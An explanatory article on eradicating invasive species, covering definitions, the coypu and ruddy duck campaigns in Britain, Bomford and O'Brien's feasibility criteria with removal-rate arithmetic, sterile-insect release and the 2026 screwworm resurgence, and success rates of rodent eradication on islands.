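# Eradicating invasive species: success rates, early detection and rapid response

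## What eradication is and how it differs from containment and control

An invasive species is an animal, plant or other organism that people have moved outside its native range, deliberately or accidentally, and that spreads and does damage there. Once one has arrived, managers can try to remove all of it (eradication), stop it spreading beyond a set area (containment), keep its numbers down year after year (control), or leave it alone. Eradication is the removal of every individual of a population from a defined area, with no immediate prospect of recolonisation. The species may still live elsewhere. Coypus, large semi-aquatic rodents from South America, have been eradicated from the wild in Britain but remain in their native range.

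### How an invasion unfolds

Biologists commonly split an invasion into arrival, establishment (the newcomers breed without further help) and spread. Fur farmers brought coypus to Britain in about 1929. In WISEArchive's *A life with introduced animals*, the zoologist Simon Baker, former deputy head of the government's Coypu Research Laboratory, traces the main wild population to three fur farms around Norwich. The escaped animals settled in the Norfolk Broads, a region of shallow lakes and marsh, and bred all year round, with five or six young to a litter. People began to worry seriously only around 1960, when coypus were widespread and were eating crops, burrowing into dyke banks and stripping out rare plants. Not every wild population spreads so widely. Baker noted in *The Eradication of Coypus from Britain* (2013) that a second one, at a sewage works near Slough, disappeared in 1956 without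 any known control.

Invasive populations can go unnoticed for decades, mostly because they start small and grow exponentially. Ten rodents that double in number every year become 320 after five years and about 10,000 after ten. The growth rate is the same throughout, but 320 rodents in a large wetland are easy to miss.

The ruddy duck, a North American bird, has a similar history. Between 1952 and 1973 about 70 young ducks flew out of a wildfowl collection at Slimbridge in Gloucestershire, and the first recorded breeding in the wild was in 1960. According to the British Ornithologists' Union's *Changes to the British List* (2026), nobody foresaw a risk at the time. By January 2000 the United Kingdom had about 6,000 ruddy ducks. Others had reached Spain, where they interbred with the endangered white-headed duck.

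Researchers measure delay in two ways. Residence time is the time since the invader arrived. Reaction time runs from either arrival or detection to the start of the campaign, and the choice of starting point can change the result a great deal. The first campaign to eradicate the coypu began in 1962, 33 years after the animal arrived but only a few years after farmers and naturalists raised the alarm. Pluess, Cannon and colleagues (2012), in *When are eradication campaigns successful?*, counted from arrival where they knew the date and from the first record where they did not. Galera, Rudak and Wódkiewicz (2022), in *Unified system describing factors related to the eradication of an alien plant species*, sorted the overlapping vocabulary of 37 articles and kept residence time as a related term, not a synonym.

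### Eradication, defended removal, containment and control

The standard definition of eradication comes from two Australian government researchers, Bomford and O'Brien (2020), in *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, a text from the mid-1990s that was later posted online. They define it as the complete and permanent removal of all wild populations from a defined area within a set time. They include the time limit because a campaign with no end date is control rather than eradication. According to BioHeritage's *Defining eradication*, eight countries that account for 80% of all pest eradications agree on almost the same wording.

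Defining eradication as "permanent" removal is difficult because no manager can promise that a species will never return. Robertson, Adriaens and colleagues (2016), in *The large‐scale removal of mammalian invasive alien species in Northern Europe*, instead require that there be no immediate prospect of recolonisation from neighbouring areas. They reviewed 15 large removals of mammals in Britain, Ireland and Belgium since 1900. Several fitted neither eradication nor control, so the researchers added a category between the two for complete removal with continuing effort to keep the area clear.

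The removal of coypus from East Anglia is a clear example of eradication. Twenty-four trappers and three foremen worked across the region from 1981, and by 1989 the campaign had removed 34,822 animals from 19,210 km². The work then stopped, the trappers left, and the laboratory closed soon afterwards.

Work on the ruddy duck continues in Britain. A programme that began in 2005 had cut the population to about 11 birds by 2024, and the last proven breeding was in 2021. The official aim is eradication, and the GB Non-native Species Secretariat's *Report pursuant to Article 24 of the Invasive Alien Species Regulation* lists the programme as such. But ducks can cross the Channel. The Council of Europe (2023) was still urging the Netherlands to deal with areas holding significant numbers, and it advised the United Kingdom to keep up its reactive control. Birds were also recorded in Flanders, according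 to a separate Council of Europe meeting record. Robertson and colleagues therefore place the British programme in their middle category. While birds remain across the Channel, Britain has to watch for arrivals and remove them. This costs roughly £10,000 a year, which is low by the standards of the field.

Containment means keeping an invader within a boundary without removing it from inside. The European Union (2019), in its regulation on invasive alien species, describes it as creating barriers that reduce the risk of spread beyond the invaded area. Containment is the official aim for the signal crayfish in England and Wales, where its numbers kept rising between 2019 and 2025. Rising numbers would be a failure of control, but they do not in themselves mean that containment has failed, because containment concerns where the crayfish are.

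Control is an open-ended effort to keep an invader's numbers low. It is the official aim for grey squirrels across Great Britain, although the GB Non-native Species Secretariat lists their population as increasing. Local trapping, often by volunteers, reduces squirrel numbers in particular woods but has not changed where the species lives. Between 1950 and 1970, the government helped to pay for local control groups and bounties against squirrels, coypus and other mammals. Robertson and colleagues point out that under a bounty, the hunter's income depends on some animals surviving. The 1981 coypu scheme instead rewarded trappers for eradicating the species. If they succeeded within six years, they would receive a bonus of three years' pay, which shrank with every day after that.

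### Why the last 1% is a different task

Killing 99% of a population is a great success for a control programme, but the New Zealand ecologist John Parkes, quoted by Bomford and O'Brien, warned managers that the same operation has failed if the aim is eradication.

Any cull that leaves a breeding remnant only postpones the next cull. Suppose a cull kills 9,900 of 10,000 feral goats. Bomford and O'Brien cite an annual increase of 75% for feral goats under culling. At that rate, the 100 survivors become 10,000 again in a little over eight years. Leaving only ten goats would add about four years. These figures are rough, because real herds would grow more slowly as food ran short.

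The remaining animals also took far more time and money to find. On Raoul Island, a New Zealand island of 2,943 hectares, hunters took 12 years to remove the goats. The last goat took 1,000 hunter-days, and the last five cost $10,000 each. This was partly because the goats had become scarce, but those that survived each annual cull had also learnt to avoid hunters and dogs. With fewer goats, the vegetation grew back, which gave them cover and enough food to double their birth rate. Hunters then had to remove twice the proportion each year to keep the herd shrinking.

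The first coypu campaign shows how a population can recover from a 90% reduction. Baker, in recollections for WISEArchive, put the population at perhaps 200,000 in the early 1960s. Trappers worked inwards in rings from the edge of the range, while coypus in the Broads, the best habitat, bred freely and their young moved into areas already trapped. The winter of 1962–63, the coldest for 200 years, probably killed nine in ten coypus. Trappers took 40,000 during the campaign, and at the time nobody could tell whether the traps or the cold had caused the decline. The campaign ended in 1965 with numbers low. Mild winters followed, the coypus recovered, and by 1977 the government was convening a group to decide what to do about them.

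The second campaign put its trappers wherever the catch per unit of effort was highest, so numbers fell at a similar rate everywhere. Baker reports a decline from about 6,000 adults in 1981 to near zero by the spring of 1987. The minister who announced the result put the population at over 10,000 (Hansard, 1989). The campaign removed 34,822 animals, which implies, on either figure, that most of the coypus trapped were born after it began.

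Eradication and control also differ in how managers know they have succeeded. They can measure the result of a control programme by crop damage or trap counts, but they learn that an eradication has left no animals only in retrospect. The laboratory later judged that the last viable coypu population had ceased to exist in April 1987, but trapping continued until January 1989. On 11 January the minister declared success but added that no one could claim with certainty that the wild coypu was extinct. Laboratory staff caught one more, an old male, that December.

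### Survivors and newcomers

An animal found in a cleared area may be a survivor of the old population or a newcomer, and a trapper can't tell which by looking at it. Reinvasion is the arrival of new individuals after a successful removal. Survivors and newcomers require very different remedies, because survivors mean that the method or effort inside the area was inadequate, while newcomers mean that animals can still get in from outside.

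In Thetford forest, East Anglia, trappers spent three years trying to clear grey squirrels from a 17 km² core. They worked over as much as 46 km², with about half a person's working year of effort annually, but the number of squirrels in the core kept rising. This was at least partly because they failed to remove the squirrels already there. Robertson and colleagues report that some radio-tagged residents were present throughout the trapping but were never caught, so immigration from the surrounding area, though the obvious explanation, could not account for the whole failure.

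The coypu laboratory found the opposite on a 30 km stretch of the River Yare. Coypus could enter at either end, so the count never stayed at zero, but staff could show with reasonable certainty that the remaining animals had come from outside. That result helped persuade the government's advisers that eradication was technically possible.

Most campaigns have no tagged animals and no closely watched study area. Bomford and O'Brien mention 27 "successful" insect eradications in California, 15 of them against a single species, the oriental fruit fly. The count alone doesn't show whether these were 15 separate invasions, or fewer invasions in which some populations fell below what the traps could detect. For pest mammals, Landcare Research's *Start and stop rules in pest eradication* describes the usual compromise after poisoning from the air. Because searching everywhere for survivors is expensive,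 managers wait for any remaining animals to breed back to detectable numbers and then repeat the operation. Waiting saves money but gives newcomers time to arrive, which makes it harder to tell whether animals found later descend from survivors.

Some areas remain permanently open to reinvasion. Trappers cleared grey squirrels from Anglesey, a Welsh island of 710 km², by 2013, but road and rail bridges join it to the mainland. They had to keep trapping a strip of mainland coast 2 km wide and 5 km long, which squirrels from the woods inland quickly recolonise. In *Quantitative decision support for eradication*, New Zealand's Department of Conservation treats preventing reinvasion as part of eradication, to be done at the same time as the killing.

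### Early detection and rapid response

Eradication is easier when the population is small, which is why managers use early detection and rapid response, meaning they find a new population early and act at once to remove it. The European Union regulation defines early detection as confirming that a specimen is present in the environment before the species has spread widely. Britain runs such a system against the yellow-legged hornet, with a public reporting app and a network of beekeepers who keep traps in likely landing areas. One nest in Hampshire was destroyed three days after it was detected. In Belgium, trappers removed a young population of 248 Pallas's squirrels from 2.7 km² with 2.3 trapper-years of work, while eradicating the coypu took 192 trapper-years. Managers often plot this relation as an "invasion curve", which shows cost rising as the invaded area grows.

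### How opinion on eradication has moved

Britain's earliest success was against the muskrat, another fur-farm escapee. In the early 1930s muskrats alarmed politicians into passing the country's first law against invasive species. The campaign that followed succeeded within five years, a rarity among such efforts worldwide, as Coates recounts in *The Muskrat's New Frontier*. At the end of that decade an insecticide campaign cleared an African malaria mosquito from north-eastern Brazil. In 1958–59 the release of sterile males removed the screw-worm, a parasitic fly of livestock, from the south-eastern United States. Results like these encouraged programmes against other well-established insects, and several went badly. Americans spent more than $200 million on the imported fire ant without eradicating it.

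By the 1970s, optimism about eradication had faded. The ecologist Graeme Caughley wrote in 1977 that most attempts had ended as "unplanned and undesired exercises in sustained yield harvesting". Two decades later, Bomford and O'Brien made a similar argument, writing that nobody had eradicated a well-established introduced vertebrate from any continent and that managers should normally choose continuing control. They acknowledged the successes on islands and cited many of them, including the British campaigns against coypu and muskrat.

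Pluess and colleagues (2012) describe a revival of interest in eradication after a period when most people thought it was very seldom achievable. In *Yes We Can!* (2018), Simberloff, Keitt and colleagues count hundreds of rat populations removed, with a success rate above 80%, and consider islands of more than 10,000 hectares feasible targets.

Success rates on islands hardly changed while opinion about eradication swung. A worldwide study, which Mongabay reported in *Stamping out invasive species has successful track record on islands, study finds* (2022), found a consistently high success rate since 1872, 88% overall, although the pace of new eradications has slowed in recent decades. The optimists and the pessimists were largely looking at different places. Robertson and colleagues reviewed 15 attempts at large removals, of which 12 succeeded, but these do little to overturn the older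 verdict on continents. Three of the 12 still need a defended boundary, nearly all took place in Britain or Ireland, and the only success on the European mainland was the removal of squirrels from 2.7 km² in Belgium.

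## The conditions an eradication must meet

Bomford and O'Brien thought managers often chose eradication because getting rid of a pest for good is appealing, without first working out whether they could do it. They proposed six criteria for deciding, drawn from goat removals on New Zealand islands, the coypu campaign in England and attempts to eradicate human diseases.

### The six criteria

Three of the criteria are essential, and a campaign that fails any one of them will fail altogether:

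1. Managers remove animals faster than the population replaces them, however many or few are left.
2. No animals arrive from outside.
3. Every animal that can breed, or will be able to, is at risk of removal.

The other three bear on whether eradication is a better choice than continuing control:

4. Managers can detect the animals when few remain.
5. The benefits, with future ones discounted, justify the cost better than control would.
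6. Law, politics and public opinion allow the work.

Bomford and O'Brien describe the last three criteria as desirable, yet they end by advising managers to attempt eradication only when they can meet all six. In practice the essential and desirable criteria overlap. Detection is not strictly necessary, because poison bait scattered over an island can kill the last rat whether or not anyone could have found it, but without detection managers can't tell whether numbers are still falling or when to stop. They don't need a full count if they have an index, such as the catch per trap, that responds to small changes near zero and reaches zero when the population does. Public consent can be essential, because a landowner who refuses access may put every animal on that land out of reach, and then the third criterion isn't met.

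Bomford and O'Brien tried the criteria on three Australian cases. The answers are their own judgements, many of them marked as doubtful.

| Criterion | Feral goats, whole mainland | Rabbits, whole mainland | Red foxes, one nature reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal outpaces increase | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| No immigration | No | Yes | Uncertain |
| All breeding animals at risk | Probably | Probably not | Yes |
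| Detectable at low density | Probably not | Probably not | Uncertain |
| Benefits favour eradication | Probably not | No | Probably |
| Social and political support | Uncertain | Probably | Yes |

Goats fail the immigration condition because farm goats escape and recreational hunters are believed to have released goats as quarry. Rabbits meet that condition, but ripping up warrens, fumigation, dogs and poison together would still miss some breeding animals, at extreme cost. In Yathong Nature Reserve in New South Wales, rangers believed they had removed every resident fox from 20,400 hectares. The first baiting cost $18,000, but young foxes kept dispersing in from the surrounding country, and baiting the margins to stop them cost another $16,000 every year.

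### How much managers must remove each year

Let λ be a population's annual growth factor, the number it multiplies by in a year when nobody removes any animals. If managers remove a fraction p of N animals and the survivors then breed, the population a year later is λ(1 − p)N. The population shrinks only if λ(1 − p) is less than 1, so the first criterion requires p to be greater than 1 − 1/λ.

For a species that quadruples every year, λ is 4 and managers must remove more than 75%. At exactly 75%, a population of 10,000 falls to 2,500 and breeds back to 10,000. At 90%, it falls to 1,000 and breeds back to 4,000, so each year multiplies it by 0.4. After ten years the expected number is 1.05, and it drops below one soon afterwards. (An expected number below one still leaves some chance that a breeding pair survives.)

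How long eradication takes depends on how far the removal rate exceeds the threshold. The same population takes 41 years to fall below one individual at a removal rate of 80% a year, but less than six years at 95%.

The thresholds for most large mammals look easier to meet. Bomford and O'Brien cite annual increases of 86% for feral pigs, 75% for feral goats under culling, 23% for donkeys and 20% for horses. These figures imply that managers must remove about 46% of pigs, 43% of goats, 19% of donkeys and 17% of horses each year, which a well-funded crew could do while animals are plentiful.

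It is difficult to remove animals faster than they reproduce at every population density. On Raoul Island, the goats' annual growth rate (λ) rose as they became scarce, while the same hunting effort removed a smaller fraction of them. When feral buffalo were shot from helicopters in northern Australia, the cost of each kill rose steeply as the herds thinned out. If a crew can shoot 60% of goats a year when they are common but only 40% when they are scarce, the herd could shrink until the crew removes 43% a year and then stay at that size, with each year's kills only offsetting its growth.

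Managers often need a different method for the end of a campaign. On Kapiti Island in New Zealand, trapping stopped working against brushtail possums once they were scarce, and hunters with trained dogs found the rest. Goat hunters fit a radio collar to a "Judas goat", release it and follow the signal to the herd it joins. This method fails with feral pigs, which are less sociable. Working in a smaller area also helps because it concentrates effort. Managers can sometimes fence a large area into sections and clear them in turn.

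Landcare Research, a New Zealand institute, now uses seven rules for eradication, three of them critical. The second, that pests must be killed faster than they can breed, matters most when eradication takes a series of operations. A single poison-bait drop can kill every rodent on an island too quickly for breeding to replace the dead. Success then depends almost entirely on the first rule, that all animals must be at risk.

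### Refuges and immigration

Suppose that 2% of the animals in the earlier population of 10,000, with λ at 4 and 90% removal, live where no trap or bait reaches them. Those 200 become 800 after one year, 3,200 after two and 12,800 after three, while the exposed animals fall from 9,800 to 3,920, then 1,568, then 627. The total drops by about half in the first year, which would look like a great success. It barely changes in the second year and reaches 13,427 in the third.

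A real refuge would fill up. If it can hold only 200 animals, about 600 young leave it each year for the treated area. The population outside then settles at 100 after each year's cull, and trappers kill 900 animals a year for as long as the programme is funded. Even killing every animal outside the refuge would not achieve eradication, because another 600 would arrive the following year.

Bomford and O'Brien point out that a method need not take every animal at any one attempt. If trappers miss 2% at random each year, the population shrinks to 8% of its size each year, and a population of 10,000 falls below one in the fourth year. Refuges arise when the same animals, or their descendants, escape every time. Some may live on cliffs or on land that trappers can't enter. Others may inherit trap-shyness or resistance to a poison, or learn to avoid unfamiliar objects such as bait stations. Combining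 methods helps because an animal that avoids one may not avoid another. The Kapiti campaign used traps, poison and dogs together for this reason.

Immigration has the same effect as a refuge, except that the untreated animals live outside the boundary. In the example above, the result would be the same if the 600 young came from the next county instead of an inaccessible gully. For that reason the ecologist Michael Usher, whom Bomford and O'Brien cite, thought a species' ability to disperse mattered more than how fast it breeds. Muskrats and coypus breed quickly but disperse slowly, and Britain eradicated both. American mink breed more slowly but travel much further, and Britain failed to eradicate them. Trappers removed an isolated Scottish population of fewer than 5,000 muskrats, while campaigns on the European continent, where muskrats were widespread, failed. Three species are too few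 to establish whether Usher was right, and the Scottish population was small as well as isolated.

### Allee effects and sterile insects

The first criterion is stricter than necessary for species with a strong Allee effect. An Allee effect is lower population growth per individual at low numbers, often because animals struggle to find mates. If the effect is strong, a population below some threshold shrinks without further killing. Suppose the threshold in the earlier example is 50 animals. At 90% removal, the population drops below 50 in the sixth year. Managers could in principle stop then instead of continuing into the eleventh year, avoiding the most expensive part of the work.

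Bomford and O'Brien note that nobody knows the minimum viable population for most pests, and that a single fertile pair is sometimes enough for a recovery. Very small populations can also die out by chance, such as through a run of male births, but managers can't count on that.

Sterile insect release creates an artificial Allee effect. Technicians breed the pest in a factory, sterilise it with radiation and release it in huge numbers. A wild female that mates with a sterile male leaves no offspring. In the 1950s Edward Knipling, an entomologist at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), worked out why the method becomes more effective as the pest becomes rarer.

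Suppose a population has W wild males and W wild females, and managers release S sterile males in each generation. If females choose at random and mate once, a fraction W/(W + S) of them mate with a fertile male. With λ now measured per generation, the next generation contains λW²/(W + S) females. The population shrinks only if S is more than (λ − 1) times W.

The table shows a population of one million females with λ at 5. In one column, managers release nine million sterile males each generation, and in the other, an insecticide kills 90% of the insects each generation. Both methods prevent 90% of the breeding at first.

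| Generation | Sterile males per wild male | Wild females with sterile release | Wild females with insecticide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 18 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 2 | 68 | 132,000 | 250,000 |
| 3 | 949 | 9,480 | 125,000 |
| 4 | 180,000 | 50 | 62,500 |
| 5 | – | Below 1 | 31,250 |

The insecticide needs 20 generations to reach the same point. This example assumes that its kill rate stays at 90%, but the rate would fall for methods that depend on finding the animals, as the animals became scarce. With sterile release, the released males search for the females themselves, and the proportion of matings that produce no offspring rises as wild males become scarce.

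Under the same formula, the method fails when the release is too small for the wild population. If the population starts at three million, nine million sterile males give a ratio of only three to one, below the required four to one. The wild population grows to 3.75 million, which lowers the ratio further, so the same release achieves less in each generation. Real programmes need a higher ratio than the formula gives, since factory-bred males may compete poorly and wild insects gather in patches. The method also has no effect on a fertile female that mated before flying in from outside.

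### The screwworm's removal and return

This method's best-known success is against the New World screwworm. The fly lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals, including people, and the larvae eat living flesh. A female can lay up to 3,000 eggs but mates only once, so if her mate is sterile, she produces no offspring.

The United States considered the fly eradicated in 1966 (Gibbs, 2026, *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*). But the fly still lived in Mexico, and the United States had not met the second criterion. Confirmed cases rose from 473 in 1971 to nearly 100,000 the following year, according to KSL's *A billion flies are now in the screwworm fight*, a CNN report from September 2026. In response, the United States and its neighbours spent the next decades pushing the fly south through Mexico and Central America to the Darién Gap, a stretch of rainforest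 between Panama and Colombia. The border there was far shorter, and a factory in Panama kept producing sterile flies to defend it.

This was a major achievement, on a scale that Bomford and O'Brien considered highly unlikely for any widespread vertebrate pest. But screwworms still lived in South America, so the cleared countries depended on the barrier to keep the insects out. In the terms Robertson and colleagues used for mammals, this was complete removal with continuing effort to keep the area clear.

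The barrier failed in 2023. Panama went from about 25 cases a year to more than 6,500, according to Brahman Journal's *New World Screwworm Facts*. The Congressional Research Service dates the fly's arrival in southern Mexico to late 2024. CDC's *New World Screwworm Outbreak* reports more than 209,400 cases in animals and 2,850 in people across Mexico and Central America. *Flesh-eating screwworm has reached the US* (Saltman, 2026) attributes the comeback to organised crime. If people moved infested animals north, a barrier designed to stop breeding flies could not have been enough without controls on that movement.

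The USDA confirmed the fly in a beef calf in Zavala County, Texas, on 3 June 2026 (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, *New World Screwworm*, 2026). For a while the US outbreak seemed to be fading, with 30 cases in June, 14 in July and four in August. Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins cited those figures as evidence that the government had kept cases low. David Taylor, an entomologist who had worked on the USDA's screwworm programme, had warned in July that cases probably wouldn't stay low, particularly if ranchers failed to report them or the fly was spreading undetected in wildlife.

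Taylor was right about the numbers. The Gilmer Mirror's *New World screwworm spreading rapidly across Southwestern states* (2026) gives 139 cases across Texas, New Mexico and Arizona by mid-November, 53 of them from that month. Texas was restricting the movement of pets and livestock in all or part of 31 counties. The fly was still spreading at the start of December, and *Screwworm spreads across the Southwest as sterile fly shortage complicates response* (Davies, 2026) reported too few sterile flies to counter it.

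The August figures show why the fourth criterion requires an index that reaches zero only when the population does. Reported cases include only the infested animals that somebody has noticed, so they can approach zero while flies breed in deer. The USDA's "inactive" label, which covered 60 of 116 cases by early November, has a similar limit. Gibbs explains that it means only that the animal needs no further measures, and flies may still be present in the area.

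The shortage of sterile flies means the first criterion is not met. In the 1960s and 1970s the programme released 500 million sterile flies a week, but the plants that produced them later closed, which Taylor attributed to overconfidence. Rollins estimated that beating the fly back would again take 400 to 500 million a week, at a time when the only plant in the hemisphere was making 100 million. A second plant opened in southern Mexico in June. By early September the government had released a billion sterile flies into Texas, as many as the earlier programme released in two weeks. By Knipling's arithmetic, a shortage also becomes harder to make up over time, because the number of sterile flies needed grows in proportion to the wild population.

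The screwworm still meets the third criterion because females mate only once. With enough sterile flies, the method could work again, but keeping the United States clear would then require either pushing the screwworm back to a defensible line or releasing sterile flies along the Mexican border indefinitely.

### Later checklists and scores

Bomford and O'Brien wrote about vertebrates. Advisers to New Zealand's successful campaign against the great white butterfly, a threat to native cresses and cabbage crops, later expanded their list to nine criteria for insects and other land arthropods. Some of the changes reflect insect biology. Because eggs far outnumber the adults that lay them, the population must shrink from one generation to the next, but not necessarily at every life stage. Each insect must be at risk at some point in its development, but not necessarily throughout. The advisers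 also asked managers to prevent emigration, because insects that leave the treated area can found new populations nearby. They added criteria for a small infested area, acceptable environmental effects and good management.

Bomford and O'Brien wanted all six criteria to be achievable before an attempt began. But the butterfly advisers thought it could be reasonable to start with several important criteria unmet, provided that managers decided beforehand what would make them stop, because a campaign often produces the knowledge and tools it lacks at the start. The advisers' rule seems better for a small, spreading population, because the infested area grows while managers wait for certainty, and a large area makes most of the other criteria harder to meet.

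Eradicating plants requires meeting more conditions, partly because their seeds can lie in the soil for years. Killing every visible plant leaves this seed bank untouched, so workers must return often enough to remove seedlings before they set seed. Galera and colleagues' scoring system includes seed longevity and the time a plant takes to mature among its 24 factors. Managers score most factors from 1 to 5. An infestation of less than one hectare scores 1 for size, and one of more than 1,000 hectares scores 5.

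Booy, Robertson and colleagues (2020), in *Using structured eradication feasibility assessment to prioritize the management*, applied a scoring scheme to 95 species that threaten the European Union, 60 of which had not yet established there. For each species they described a likely invasion and a realistic way of eradicating it. At least three experts then independently scored effectiveness, practicality, cost, impact, acceptability, the window of opportunity, the likelihood of reinvasion and overall feasibility. Workshop participants agreed on the final scores. Feasibility was not correlated with the risk a species posed, so funders who rank species by risk alone could spend money on invaders that nobody can remove. However, the list contained only species already rated as high or very high risk, and a range that narrow would hide all but a strong correlation.

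It is unknown whether such scores predict success, because no published study appears to have scored a set of campaigns in advance and then counted which succeeded. Booy and colleagues compared expert scores with one another and with the size of the invasion, but for most of their species there was no campaign whose outcome they could have checked. Galera and colleagues offer a common format for recording campaigns, which would make a test possible. Studies of past campaigns provide better evidence for some individual factors, especially infested area.

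Landcare Research suggests that managers can also judge feasibility by whether anyone has eradicated the same pest in similar circumstances. There are hundreds of precedents for rats on islands, but there may be none for a newly arrived insect. The butterfly advisers had little or no precedent to go on. They repeatedly graded each criterion as not met, marginally met or substantially met, and often disagreed at first. They grew more confident even as the butterfly's known range expanded, because they were learning that they could find and kill it. The campaign succeeded, but a single success can't show whether low grades would have predicted a failure.

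## The record on islands, especially against rats and mice

Islands suit eradication because the sea keeps most newcomers out. Managers can also drop poison bait from helicopters, which can put a whole population of rats or mice at risk within days.

### How a rodent campaign works

The usual bait is a cereal pellet containing brodifacoum, a poison that stops blood from clotting. Older poisons of this type may need several days of feeding to kill a rat, but one meal of brodifacoum can be enough. Symptoms appear slowly, so a rat has usually eaten a lethal dose before it feels ill and can learn to avoid the bait.

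*Rat eradication using aerial baiting* (Broome, Golding and colleagues, 2017) sets out the procedure for New Zealand's Department of Conservation. Planners first map all the ground where a rat could live, including offshore rock stacks and islets in lakes, because rats on an unbaited rock could swim back. All rats easily swim 50 metres. Norway rats could often cross 500 metres every year, and planners can rule out swimming only for islands several kilometres from the nearest rats. Planners also take DNA samples from the island's rats and from likely sources of newcomers. If a rat turns up later, its DNA can show whether it descends from survivors or came from elsewhere.

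A spinning disc on a bucket slung under the helicopter throws pellets up to 50 metres to each side, while satellite navigation keeps the pilot on parallel lines. Pilots usually overlap the strips by half, so if each strip is 100 metres wide, they fly lines 50 metres apart and cover every point twice. To put 10 kg of bait on each hectare, they sow 5 kg per hectare on each pass. If one pass drifts off course, the ground it misses still gets half the bait. Pilots fly extra lines along coasts and cliffs, where gaps are most likely.

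On temperate islands, teams drop bait in winter, when rodents are few and short of food and many native birds are away. Most teams make a second drop some weeks later.

The second drop matters because even a high kill rate can leave survivors. Suppose an island has 10,000 rats and each has a small chance q of surviving, independently of the others. The probability that none survives is (1 − q)^10,000, or roughly e^(−10,000q). For a 90% chance of eradication, q must be about 1 in 100,000. A single drop that misses 0.3% of the rats leaves about 30. If a second drop independently misses 0.3% of those, the expected number of survivors falls to 0.09, giving a 91% chance of eradication. But if the same rats escape both times, perhaps because they dislike the bait, the second drop achieves little.

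Baiting avoids the steep rise in cost that goat hunters faced on Raoul Island, because flying a helicopter over a valley with one rat costs the same as flying over one with a thousand. But the crew can't easily tell how well the bait is working, so they usually wait up to two years before declaring success or failure.

Broome and colleagues advise managers to set up biosecurity (checks that stop rats from arriving on boats and in cargo) well before the first bait drop. The operation itself brings in a lot of cargo, any of which could carry a rat.

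### What the 88% success rate leaves out

The worldwide success rate of 88% comes from Spatz, Holmes and colleagues (2022), *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication as a key island restoration*. They used the Database of Island Invasive Species Eradications, which researchers have built up since 2010. They excluded trials, poorly documented cases, and operations that covered only part of an island, which left 1,550 attempts on 998 islands between 1872 and 2019. Each attempt is one species on one island, so removing both rats and cats from an island counts as two.

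Of these attempts, 1,081 succeeded and 146 failed, a success rate of 88%. This rate excludes 167 attempts that removed the species but it later returned from elsewhere, and 156 that had no final result because they were planned, under way, awaiting confirmation or abandoned.

Crews removed every animal in just under 90% of the attempts with a known result, including 167 where the species later reinvaded. If those 167 count as failures because the result did not last, the success rate is 78%.

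| Target | Attempts | Succeeded | Reinvaded | Failed | Success rate without reinvasions | Rate if reinvasions count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vertebrates | 1,550 | 1,081 | 167 | 146 | 88% | 78% |
| Rats | 820 | 545 | 135 | 74 | 88% | 72% |
| Mice | 91 | 51 | 7 | 19 | 73% | 66% |
| Cats | 117 | 80 | 5 | 12 | 87% | 82% |
| Goats, deer and other ungulates (excluding pigs) | 185 | 150 | 4 | 13 | 92% | 90% |

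Omitting abandoned attempts is more of a problem, because a campaign that runs out of money halfway leaves animals on the island but doesn't lower the success rate.

Spatz and colleagues also warn that people under-report failures. This probably inflates the success rate, but even if there were another 124 unreported failures, almost as many as the database records, the rate would still be 80%.

Most of the islands were small, which is a greater limitation. Half of the successful rat eradications were on islands of about ten hectares or less, while the median for ungulates was about 510 hectares. The 88% rate for rats is therefore good evidence about small islands, but much weaker evidence about islands a thousand times larger.

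### Why the rates differ

Rats came back to about one in five of the islands cleared of them, while ungulates came back to fewer than one in 30. Rats swim and stow away on boats, but goats rarely reach an island unless somebody brings them. The second criterion, that no animals arrive from outside, is therefore much harder to meet for rats.

Counting reinvasions as failures also narrows the gap between rats and mice from 15 percentage points to six. Crews remove rats more reliably than mice, but attempts on rats produce lasting results only slightly more often. The figure for mice is less certain because it comes from only 70 completed attempts. With the usual 95% margin of error, the underlying rate could be anywhere from the low 60s to the low 80s in percent.

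On inhabited islands the success rate was 82%, which implies about 89% on uninhabited ones. Rats on inhabited islands can eat food, rubbish and livestock feed instead of bait, and pilots can't scatter poison over houses. Inhabited islands also tend to be larger, so people may not account for the whole difference. Lord Howe Island, an Australian island of 1,455 hectares, had 350 residents, some of whom opposed the eradication. In 2019, crews there baited about 300 built-up hectares from the ground and the higher, forested land from the air, according to *The Lord Howe Island Rodent Eradication* by Harper, Pahor and Birch. Using two methods can leave gaps in bait coverage where they meet.

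Snow, Kohen and colleagues (2025), in *Forty-five years of removal campaigns for feral ungulates reveal strategies for success*, reviewed 54 campaigns, mostly against pigs and goats, of which 32 achieved their goal. On mainlands 17 of 29 failed, compared with about a fifth of the 25 on islands, even though most of the mainland campaigns aimed only to reduce numbers as far as possible, which should have been easier than eradication. However, the effect of location was not statistically significant in a model that also included area, methods and complexity, and 54 campaigns are too few to separate such factors well.

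Crews removed most of these animals by hunting and trapping, so they faced the rising costs that baiting avoids. In the one campaign that tracked costs over time, costs rose 84-fold for the last 1% of the pigs.

### From small islands to South Georgia

New Zealand's first rat eradications happened by accident, when people testing baits to control rats found they had removed them all. Towns and Broome (2003), in *From small Maria to massive Campbell*, describe how carefully planned campaigns developed from there over four decades. Pilots had long dropped bait to control rabbits and possums, but managers considered eradication "not feasible". Garden, McClelland and Broome (2019), in *The history of the aerial application of rodenticide in New Zealand*, credit four developments with changing that: satellite guidance, suitable bait, purpose-built buckets and stronger poisons such as brodifacoum.

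Crews then took on much larger islands. Kapiti Island was seven times larger than any island where New Zealanders had previously tried to remove rats (Broome, *Beyond Kapiti*). Canada had already cleared Norway rats from Langara Island (3,100 hectares). New Zealand baited Campbell Island (11,300 hectares) in 2001 and Australia baited Macquarie Island (12,800 hectares) in 2011, both successfully. Attempts to eradicate weeds and insects tend to fail over much smaller areas.

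South Georgia, a British territory in the South Atlantic, was more than eight times as large. Rats had lived there for about two centuries, after arriving on sealing and whaling ships. The campaign covered 1,087 km² and cost £10 million, according to *Stowaway rats eradicated from British island territory of South Georgia* (2018). That is about £92 per hectare.

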